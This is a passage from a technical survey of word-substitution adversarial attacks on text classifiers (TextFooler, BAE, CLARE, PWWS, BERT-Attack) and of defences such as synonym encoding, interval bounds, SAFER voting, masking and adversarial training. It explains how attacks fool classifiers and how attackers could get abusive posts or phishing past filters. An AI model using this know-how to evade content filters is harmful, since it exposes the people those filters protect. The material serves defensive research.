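Judges also found the new texts harder to spot, with their accuracy falling to 58.8 percent on short reviews. The word-similarity limit reduced the attack's success the most. Removing it raised the success rate on Yelp from 5.3 to 74.6 percent, while removing the sentence-similarity limit raised it to 22.9 percent and removing the grammar check raised it to 5.8 percent.

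The stricter limits make errors in both directions, so about 10 percent may not be the true success rate of valid attacks. They let through bad grammar that LanguageTool misses. When Chiang and Lee examined TFAdjusted's swaps in news texts against RoBERTa, 41.5 percent were other forms of the original word and only 4.2 percent were matched-sense synonyms. In one text, "world oil market" became "world oil marketed". The limits also block valid swaps, since many good synonyms have a similarity below 0.9. Chiang and Lee did not rerun any attack with the invalid swaps removed, so TFAdjusted's result is the closest measurement of attack success without them.

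People can find valid swaps that these limits would probably exclude. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which people rewrote film reviews word by word, under strict instructions to keep them valid, and made the classifier err in about half of the cases. This rate isn't directly comparable with TFAdjusted's, because people and programs search differently and the rules were not the same, but it suggests that TFAdjusted's low success rate partly reflects how crude its limits are. In most comparisons, raters' naturalness scores showed no statistically significant difference between the human and machine versions.

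### What readers make of nine attacks

Early studies used few raters. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) used five, who labelled original and altered texts about equally well. Both that study and the particle swarm study, which used three workers per text, decided each label by majority vote, which can hide disagreement. If each reader independently has a 70 percent chance of choosing the original label, most of a group of three will choose it 78 percent of the time, and most of a group of five 84 percent.

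Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people. The participants read film and service reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks to fool DistilBERT. Their individual answers matched the original label for 88.8 percent of the unaltered reviews and 71.9 percent of the altered ones. The attacks therefore account for about 17 of the 28 points of disagreement on altered reviews, and the other 11 reflect how often people disagreed with the dataset's labels even when the text was unaltered.

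The rate ranged from 85.9 percent for TextFooler to 55.4 percent for both BAE and CLARE, with PWWS at 74.8 percent and BERT-Attack at 71.1 percent. With two labels, 55 percent is close to chance. Participants rated meaning preservation at only 1.7 out of 4 for both BAE and CLARE, so the substitutions had presumably reversed the meaning of some texts and destroyed it in others.

These results fit poorly with the WordNet classes. Over 90 percent of TextFooler's swaps in news texts were classed as "other", compared with only 7 percent of PWWS's, yet readers gave TextFooler's texts the original label more often. The swap counts and the readers' labels come from different collections, but Chiang and Lee found almost the same share of "other" swaps when TextFooler attacked film reviews. A near neighbour that isn't a synonym can still keep a review positive, and a synonym for the wrong sense of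 a word may make the sentence hard to understand.

Participants suspected that a computer had changed 60.3 percent of the altered reviews and 21.4 percent of the originals. They were most suspicious of texts with unclear meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that texts with grammar errors looked less suspicious, but they may have swapped the "yes" and "no" answers. The survey asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "no" means that it contained errors. Participants suspected 73.0 percent of the texts in the "no" group and 44.6 percent in the "yes" group, which would mean that errors raised suspicion. The same swap would explain why BERT-Attack had the fewest texts with errors when people saw only the altered version, and the most when they compared it with the original.

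A language model could judge the texts in place of the human readers at much lower cost, but its overall agreement with people would be a poor measure of its quality. A judge that always answered "the original label still applies" would agree with these participants on 85.9 percent of TextFooler's texts and 55.4 percent of BAE's without examining them. Researchers would need to measure what share of the changed labels the judge catches and check whether it makes the same mistakes as the victim classifier, especially if the two models are closely related.

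### Context or looser limits?

In the survey, the three attacks that take candidates from a masked language model kept the label less often than TextFooler. These attacks also limit the replacement word less strictly, so a high success rate doesn't necessarily mean that using context produces better replacements.

The limits in the next table come from Chiang and Lee. Zhang and colleagues measured the success rates against DistilBERT on short film reviews, with at most 75 queries per text. The share of texts that kept their label comes from the survey. The last column is the product of the two rates, which estimates how often an attack fools the classifier without changing the correct label.

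| Attack | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success rate | Label kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | 63.3% | 85.9% | 54% |
| BERT-Attack | none | 0.7 or lower | 64.0% | 71.1% | 46% |
| PWWS | none | none | 57.3% | 74.8% | 43% |
| BAE | none | 0.936 | 61.5% | 55.4% | 34% |

TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE have nearly the same success rate, but TextFooler's is much higher than the others' when texts whose true label changed are excluded. This estimate is rough because the survey pooled three collections and deliberately mixed lightly and heavily altered texts. The survey also used looser limits for TextFooler than the word-similarity threshold of 0.7 that Jin and colleagues describe.

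BAE has the strictest limit on sentence similarity in the table, but its texts kept their label least often. One reason is that BAE compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so small losses can add up. Another is that changing a single word barely affects a sentence encoder's output. This is consistent with the TFAdjusted experiment, in which the limit on word similarity mattered far more than the other limits.

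Several experiments hold part of the attack constant.

- Morris and colleagues ran a greedy and a genetic search under identical limits. On short film reviews, the genetic search succeeded 95.0 percent of the time and the greedy search 91.1 percent under TextFooler's limits, and 12.0 and 10.6 percent under TFAdjusted's. Changing the limits moved the success rate by about 80 points, and changing the search by less than four. Both searches used a fixed candidate list, so this says nothing directly about context.
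- Zhang and colleagues gave every attack the same number of queries but left its other settings alone. Against BERT, TextFooler succeeded more often than BAE on all five collections and more often than BERT-Attack on four. Context gave no general advantage here, even with looser limits.
- Xu and colleagues held every attack to the same sentence-similarity limit, and CLARE beat TextFooler both on success rate and with human raters. This is the best evidence for context, but CLARE can also insert and merge words, and the raters saw a selected set of texts.
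- In the SemAttack experiments, contextual neighbours beat WordNet synonyms with the same search and victim, but the contextual lists offered more candidates.

Readers accepted the original label for 83 percent of the film reviews CLARE altered in one of these human studies and for 55 percent of the reviews it altered in the other, so the filter and the choice of texts can matter as much as the attack. A clean test, which none of these experiments fully provides, would give a fixed and a contextual list the same length, search, query limit and word-level filter, and would count a success only when readers still chose the original label.

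Context can still help preserve meaning if the model that proposes the words has learned to preserve it. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT to place sentences with synonyms close together and sentences with antonyms far apart, then trained it further on film reviews. Their attack succeeded on 65.4 percent of short reviews, compared with 56.4 percent for ordinary BERT, and its score for similarity of meaning was 0.792, up from 0.654. The figures for ordinary BERT almost exactly match the paper's results for BAE, so the two attacks may have used different limits. A variant trained more strictly reached a similarity of 0.848 but succeeded on only 60.6 percent. The examples chosen to showcase the attack also contain flaws, such as replacing "top" with "high" and producing "the script are immaculate".

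### When an attacker doesn't need a paraphrase

Someone who wants to get a message past a filter may not care whether the altered text is a faithful paraphrase. Morris and colleagues mention people who share illegal PDF files. Their readers know that someone has altered the document to evade detection and don't mind, as long as they can still use it. An advertiser whose spam is oddly worded may still make a sale. On this view, a readable text that the classifier gets wrong is a security problem, and real attackers don't need to meet requirements such as natural style or a similarity of 0.98.

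Dyrmishi and colleagues agree that the right criteria depend on the threat, but they argue that most harmful text has to have its intended effect on human readers. Fake news about a politician fails if the attack has changed his name to one that no reader recognises, and a phishing email fails if its awkward vocabulary makes the recipient suspicious. For such uses, the 60 percent of altered reviews that aroused suspicion are a problem for the attacker.

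Under the security argument, clumsy wording and small changes of meaning are acceptable, but a changed label is not, because a filter should let through an abusive post that an attack has made harmless. The relevant figure for this attacker is therefore the share of altered texts that keep their label, and the attacker can improve on it by reading the results and discarding failures. BAE's rate is 55.4 percent, so if three altered versions of a text were independent, at least one would keep the label 91 percent of the time. The real figure would be lower because versions of the same text usually share some swaps, but an attacker who needs only one working message can tolerate frequent failures.

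## What do defences assume about the replacements?

Many defences assume that the attacker chooses replacements from a fixed list, usually each word's neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding. The defender tries to make swaps from that list harmless.

### One code for each group of synonyms

One defence replaces every word with a code for its group of synonyms before the text reaches the classifier. If "film" and "movie" share a code, swapping one for the other leaves the classifier's input unchanged, so no attack can exploit that swap.

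The groups are hard to form because joining all words that a chain of neighbours connects puts "good" and "terrible" in one group. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* that this kind of grouping gave 71.3 percent accuracy on long film reviews, both with and without an attack. Accuracy was the same in both cases because no listed swap changes the classifier's input. But their undefended networks scored 87 to 89 percent on unaltered reviews, so the defence lowered accuracy on those reviews by about 16 points.

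The Synonym Encoding Method, from Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, builds its groups more cautiously.

1. It goes through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest.
2. For a word without a code, it finds up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5. If any of them has a code, the word takes the code of the closest one. Otherwise the word becomes its own code.
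3. It gives the same code to any of those neighbours that still lack one.

The classifier trains on encoded texts, and the program encodes every new text in the same way.

This procedure can give neighbouring words different codes. Suppose "good" is a neighbour of "decent", "decent" of "passable", and "passable" of "poor", and that "good" and "poor" are the two most common of these words. The procedure encodes "good" and its neighbour "decent" as "good", and "poor" and its neighbour "passable" as "poor". This keeps "good" and "poor" distinct, but an attacker who replaces "decent" with "passable" changes the classifier's input from "good" to "poor".

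Encoding does not stop every attack. In Wang and colleagues' 2021 paper on the Fast Gradient Projection Method, the attack lowered an encoded convolutional network's accuracy on 200 news texts from 87.5 to 78.5 percent. Without encoding, the attack reduced accuracy to 37.5 percent. Across three text collections and three kinds of network, encoding lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

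### Guarantees for every listed swap

A certified defence proves that no permitted combination of swaps can change the label. Suppose the true label leads by a margin of 2, the attacker may change at most five words, and no listed swap can lower the margin by more than 0.3, whatever the rest of the text contains. Five swaps can then lower the margin by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The true label still leads by at least 0.5, so the defender can certify that label without trying the combinations.

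A neural network doesn't come with a limit like 0.3, so the defender has to compute one. Jia and colleagues do this with interval bound propagation, which tracks a range of possible values through the network.

1. At each position, the method collects the vectors of the original word and all its listed replacements. It records the smallest and largest value of each entry, which together define a box containing all the vectors.
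2. It computes the range of each value in the next layer, then the layer after that. For a weighted sum, the upper limit combines the largest inputs where the weights are positive with the smallest inputs where they are negative. The lower limit does the reverse.
3. At the output, it checks whether the true label wins even in the worst case that the ranges allow.

The earlier two-entry example shows why these ranges can be too wide. The word w = (1, 0) has the candidates a = (0, 1), b = (0.5, 0) and c = (2, 1), so the first entry runs from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1. If the next layer computes the first entry minus twice the second, the box allows values from −2 to 2. The four real words give only 1, −2, 0.5 and 0. The value 2 comes from the corner (2, 0), which is not the vector of any of these words.

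Such errors can grow from layer to layer, so Jia and colleagues train the network to keep the ranges narrow. They minimise

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper limit on the worst-case loss,

where κ sets the weight of the guarantee. Training starts with boxes shrunk to the original word vectors and expands them gradually. Using full-sized boxes from the start cost a convolutional network 5 points of certified accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee.

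On long film reviews, this network had a certified accuracy of 74.2 percent. Its accuracy under a genetic attack was 75.0 percent, so its true accuracy against the worst listed swaps lies between those figures. The median review had 10³¹ possible versions. Checking 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81 percent, compared with 89 percent after normal training.

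For a network trained on randomly altered texts, accuracy under the attack was 35.2 percent, but the method could certify an accuracy of only 0.3 percent. A missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists, because the computed ranges may be too wide.

### Voting over random synonyms

Bounds of this kind are hard to compute for large models such as BERT, but SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, needs only the classifier's labels. It makes many copies of a text, replacing each word with one chosen at random from a set of up to 100 related words, which includes the word itself. The final prediction is the label that the classifier gives to the most copies.

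An attacker who swaps a word changes the set from which the copies draw. If the old and new sets largely overlap, most copies could have come from either text. Let q be the share of words that the two sets have in common in the worst listed case. For R changed positions, the vote share of any label can change by at most

1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R.

Word swaps could lower the true label's vote share by the maximum shift and raise its rival's by the same amount, so the certificate requires a lead of more than twice that shift. For example, if the sets share at least 98 of their 100 words, five swaps can shift a vote share by at most 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 0.096. A label with 70 percent of the votes against 30 has a lead of 0.40, well above the required 0.19. The method estimates the vote shares from a sample, so the certificate holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty.

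When fewer than 100 words are connected through chains of synonyms, SAFER gives them all the same set. Swapping words within such a group doesn't change the distribution of copies, just as swapping words that share a code doesn't change the input. Larger groups need separate sets, and choosing the size of these sets is a compromise. With sets of 20 words, a convolutional network had an ordinary accuracy of 88.5 percent on unaltered film reviews, but a certified accuracy of only 65.6 percent. With sets of 100, the figures were 88.1 and 81.2 percent. With sets of 1,000, the copies differed so much from the original that ordinary accuracy fell to 67.5 percent and certified accuracy to 65.1 percent.

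Ye and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 87.35 percent on these reviews with BERT, whose ordinary accuracy without the defence was 91 percent. They reran interval bounds with their own synonym list and got 79.74 percent, higher than the 74.2 percent Jia and colleagues reported. Certified accuracy depends on which replacements the synonym list permits, so figures from different lists are hard to compare.

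A simpler defence classifies one random copy of the text instead of taking a vote. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, argue that a fixed synonym code may still leave an altered text on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, so they substitute random synonyms during both training and use. On film reviews, the defence raised an LSTM's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 26.3 to 82.2 percent and lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 88.8 to 87.0 percent.

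Some of that protection may come from random variation in the scores the attacker sees. PWWS compares the classifier's scores before and after each swap, but here the random replacements also change with each query, which can affect the difference. An attack that averaged the scores from several queries for each candidate might do better.

### When the replacement is not on the list

In the example with a margin of 2, suppose the attacker makes four listed swaps and takes the fifth replacement from a masked language model. The new word is not on the defender's list and lowers the margin by 1.2. The total fall can now reach 4 × 0.3 + 1.2 = 2.4, which is enough to change the label.

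The certificate was correct, but it does not apply to this text. The attack could still fail, because the unlisted word alone would leave a margin of 0.8 and the attacker would have to find swaps that together change the classifier's prediction.

The same problem arises with SAFER. If the unlisted word's set shares only 50 of 100 words with the original's, and the sets for the other four swaps share 98, the limit on the change in vote shares rises from 0.096 to about 0.54. The required lead is then more than 1, which is impossible. Ye and colleagues leave attacks that use words from outside the list to future work. They suggest adding a marker for unknown words to every list, but call this naive. Attacks such as CLARE can also insert words, and a guarantee about substitutions doesn't cover insertions.

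Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, measured how much less effective defences are when they don't know the attacker's synonym list. The attackers used counter-fitted neighbours, and the defenders used either the same list or one they made from ordinary GloVe embeddings. The table gives BERT's accuracy on news texts attacked by TextFooler. ASCC, the main defence of Dong and colleagues, and the related method DNE both train the classifier on mixtures of a word's vector and those of its listed synonyms.

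| Defence | Same list as the attacker | Different list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |

The undefended classifier scored 19.1 percent, so each defence lost more than half of its benefit with a different list. Knowing the list lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by only 0.5 to 0.9 points. These tests used a version of SAFER that averages the classifier's scores instead of counting votes, so SAFER's certificate doesn't apply directly to these figures.

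### Defences that need no list

Random masking hides words instead of replacing them. The classifier labels many copies of a text, each with different words hidden, and the defence combines the results. A swapped word can affect only the copies in which it is visible.

Suppose each copy hides each word independently with 90 percent probability. All five changed words are then hidden in 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the copies, whatever the replacements are. The attack can therefore shift a label's vote share by at most 41 points, so the true label is safe if it leads by more than 82 points. For a single changed word, a lead of more than 20 points is enough. This guarantee holds for any replacement word but weakens as the number of changes grows, whereas SAFER can allow changes at every position if the replacements are on the list.

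Masking most of a text's words also removes information the classifier uses. In Li and colleagues' tests on news texts, masking 90 percent of the words lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy from 94.5 to 91.7 percent.

Adversarial training in embedding space leaves the words alone and moves their vectors. For a text with embeddings X and label y, it looks for the displacement δ that raises the loss most, then trains the classifier to label the moved text correctly:

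minimise the average of max L(X + δ, y), with |δ| ≤ ε.

Some defences train the classifier on texts whose word vectors have been moved. The moved vectors need not match real words, so this method needs no synonym list, but it assumes that the damaging replacements lie within the region it searches around the original vectors. FreeLB, one such method, normally keeps the maximum distance, ε, very small. Li and colleagues removed that limit and let the search take up to 30 steps, calling the result FreeLB++. Its accuracy on unaltered news texts was 95.1 percent, compared with 94.5 percent for ordinary BERT. After too many steps, though, the altered texts may no longer resemble the originals, and training on them makes the classifier worse.

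A detector looks for words that an attacker has replaced. Wang and colleagues describe DISP, a 2019 method that trains one model to judge how likely each word is to have been altered and another to estimate the original word's vector. The classifier then uses the estimated vector, with no change to its training.

A detector can work without a list of replacements, but only if replaced words look different from words that belong in the text. An awkward substitution such as "encountered sales rep" should be easy to detect. Replacements from a masked language model are harder to detect because the model predicts them from the surrounding words.

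False alarms can also be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts are attacks, and a detector flags 90 percent of the attacks and 5 percent of the ordinary texts. It flags 90 attacks and 495 ordinary texts, so only about 15 percent of its warnings are correct. If the system automatically tries to restore the original words in flagged texts, most of the words it changes will not have been altered.

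### Does training on one attack protect against another?

Adversarial training can also use real words. Wang and colleagues' 2021 defence uses the Fast Gradient Projection Method to swap words in each training text. It chooses the swaps to fool the current classifier, because swaps that worked at the start of training may not work later. The training objective combines the loss on the original text, the loss on the altered text, and a penalty for any difference between the classifier's scores for the two texts.

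They tested the trained classifiers against five attacks: the gradient attack used in training, sign matching, GSA, PWWS and the improved genetic algorithm (IGA). On 200 news texts, a convolutional network scored 88.0 percent under each attack and 89.0 percent on the unaltered versions, so each attack reduced the number of correct classifications by two. Without the defence, the same attacks reduced accuracy to between 30.0 and 72.0 percent. Across all collections and networks, the defence lowered accuracy on the full sets of unaltered texts by 0.1 to 1.3 points.

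The penalty on score differences accounts for part of the benefit. Without it, the trained network's accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.0 instead of 88.0 percent. With or without the penalty, training on one search method helped against the others. All five attacks chose from synonyms, so the results don't show whether the training protects against words from another source.

Dong and colleagues found that protection on film reviews was less even across attacks. A convolutional network trained on swaps chosen by the first-order estimate kept 74.1 percent accuracy under PWWS but only 51.2 percent under the genetic attack. They attribute this to the estimate, which is local and often misses the most damaging replacements. The LSTM showed the opposite pattern, with 66.7 percent accuracy under PWWS and 72.5 percent under the genetic attack.

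Their own method, ASCC, looks for the worst weighted average of the vectors of a word and its listed synonyms. In the two-entry example, no such average reaches the empty corner (2, 0), so the model isn't needlessly trained against that point, which interval bounds would include. The method also penalises even mixtures of many words, which keeps the training examples close to real ones. The LSTM trained this way scored 79.0 percent under the genetic attack and 77.1 percent under PWWS. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 82.5 percent, compared with 88.5 percent after normal training.

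Adding a batch of ready-made adversarial texts to the training data is much less effective. Wang and Wang trained a convolutional network on film reviews plus texts that PWWS had altered, equal to 10 percent of the data. PWWS then reduced accuracy to 10.5 percent, slightly below the 13.5 percent without this training. Training against very specific changes also transfers poorly. The single-word defence of Xu and colleagues left TextFooler almost as successful on news as before.

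Li and colleagues test more directly whether protection carries over to contextual replacements. They trained BERT with FreeLB and varied only ε. Raising ε from 0.01 to 1 allowed larger displacements and improved accuracy under TextFooler, which takes neighbours from a fixed list, from 30.5 to 45.8 percent. Accuracy did not improve under BERT-Attack, which uses words suggested by a language model, and went from 43.6 to 42.5 percent. Contextual replacements may lie in directions that the training did not explore, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

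### Defences under the same attacks

The attacks that papers use to test their own defences often differ from paper to paper in word lists, query limits and numbers of changes. Li and colleagues' benchmark applies the same constraints to every defence. Attackers can use at most 50 candidates per word and change up to 30 percent of the words in a news text or 10 percent in a long film review. The altered text must have a sentence similarity to the original of at least 0.84, and the number of queries cannot exceed 50 times the length of the text.

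The table shows BERT's accuracy with some of these defences. All defenders worked without the attacker's synonym list, but the figures in the row for added attack texts apply to a defender who knew which attack to expect.

| Defence | News, unaltered | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack | Reviews, unaltered | Reviews, TextFooler | Reviews, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
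| Added attack texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| Random masking | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ gave the best protection in three of the four attacked columns without reducing accuracy on unaltered texts. Against BERT-Attack on news, random masking did almost 8 points better. Even at the best result in the table, 51.5 percent, the attack defeated the classifier on nearly half of the texts it would normally label correctly.

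ASCC did far worse here than in Dong and colleagues' tests, where it kept 76 to 79 percent accuracy on film reviews. Those tests used smaller networks, and the defence had the same list as the attacker. SAFER worked much better on reviews than on news when its list differed from the attacker's, so how much a mismatch reduces accuracy depends on the texts as well as the method.

The way a defence combines its predictions for altered copies of a text can make it look stronger than it is. When SAFER counted votes instead of averaging scores, its accuracy on news under TextFooler rose from 31.8 to 78.6 percent. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the attacker losing feedback. Votes are often nearly unanimous, so a swap that helps the attacker may not visibly change the result.

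Random masking supports this explanation. Masking only 5 percent of the words gave 21.5 percent accuracy with averaged scores, barely better than no defence, but 68.6 percent with votes. Such light masking leaves most swaps visible in nearly every copy, so voting must have raised accuracy by hiding the attacker's progress. An attack that needs only labels, or one prepared on a substitute classifier, would test these systems better. Li and colleagues recommend using averaged scores to compare defences.

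### Newer guarantees and current classifiers

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) bounds how sensitive a classifier is to each entry of its input. Its growth bound matrix M records the largest possible rate of change of every output with respect to every input entry, over the whole permitted range. If a swap moves the input by δ, output i can change by at most

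Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

For example, if one output has limits of 0.5 and 0.2 for two entries, a displacement of (1, −1) can change it by at most 0.7. This bound uses the steepest slope anywhere in the range, so unlike the first-order estimate, it holds for large displacements, though it may be much larger than the actual change.

Training adds the entries of M to the loss to make the network less sensitive to all its inputs, which doesn't require the attacker's synonym list. Certifying a text still requires knowing how far the replacements can move the vectors. The paper criticises other certified defences for assuming access to the attacker's list, but its own formal guarantee also covers only a specified set of words.

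The paper reports 84.3 percent certified accuracy on long film reviews, about 16.7 percentage points more than interval bounds in its comparison. It covers convolutional networks, LSTMs and S4, a newer kind of network that, like an LSTM, reads text in sequence. Two of the same researchers and a colleague extended this work in 2026 with S-GBT, which also bounds the effect of curvature.

Attacks from 2025 and 2026, including Singh and colleagues' genetic attack, still defeat fine-tuned encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa. Fazla and colleagues attacked a RoBERTa propaganda detector that had been adversarially trained. It looked fairly robust against BERT-Attack, but their more intensive beam search defeated it on nearly every text. A defence's measured strength therefore depends on how much effort the test allows the attacker, as well as on where the replacement words come from.

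There is less evidence about large language models that classify texts from a prompt. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization* cites research from 2023 and 2024 reporting that these models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples when used as classifiers. Its own experiments use much smaller networks, and high success rates against BERT can't be assumed to hold for a prompted model from 2026.

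SAFER could in principle protect such a model, because it needs only the model's predicted labels, not its parameters. But the model would have to classify many randomly altered copies of each text. The benchmark used 100 copies per news item, so the defence would take about 100 times as much computation as a single prediction.
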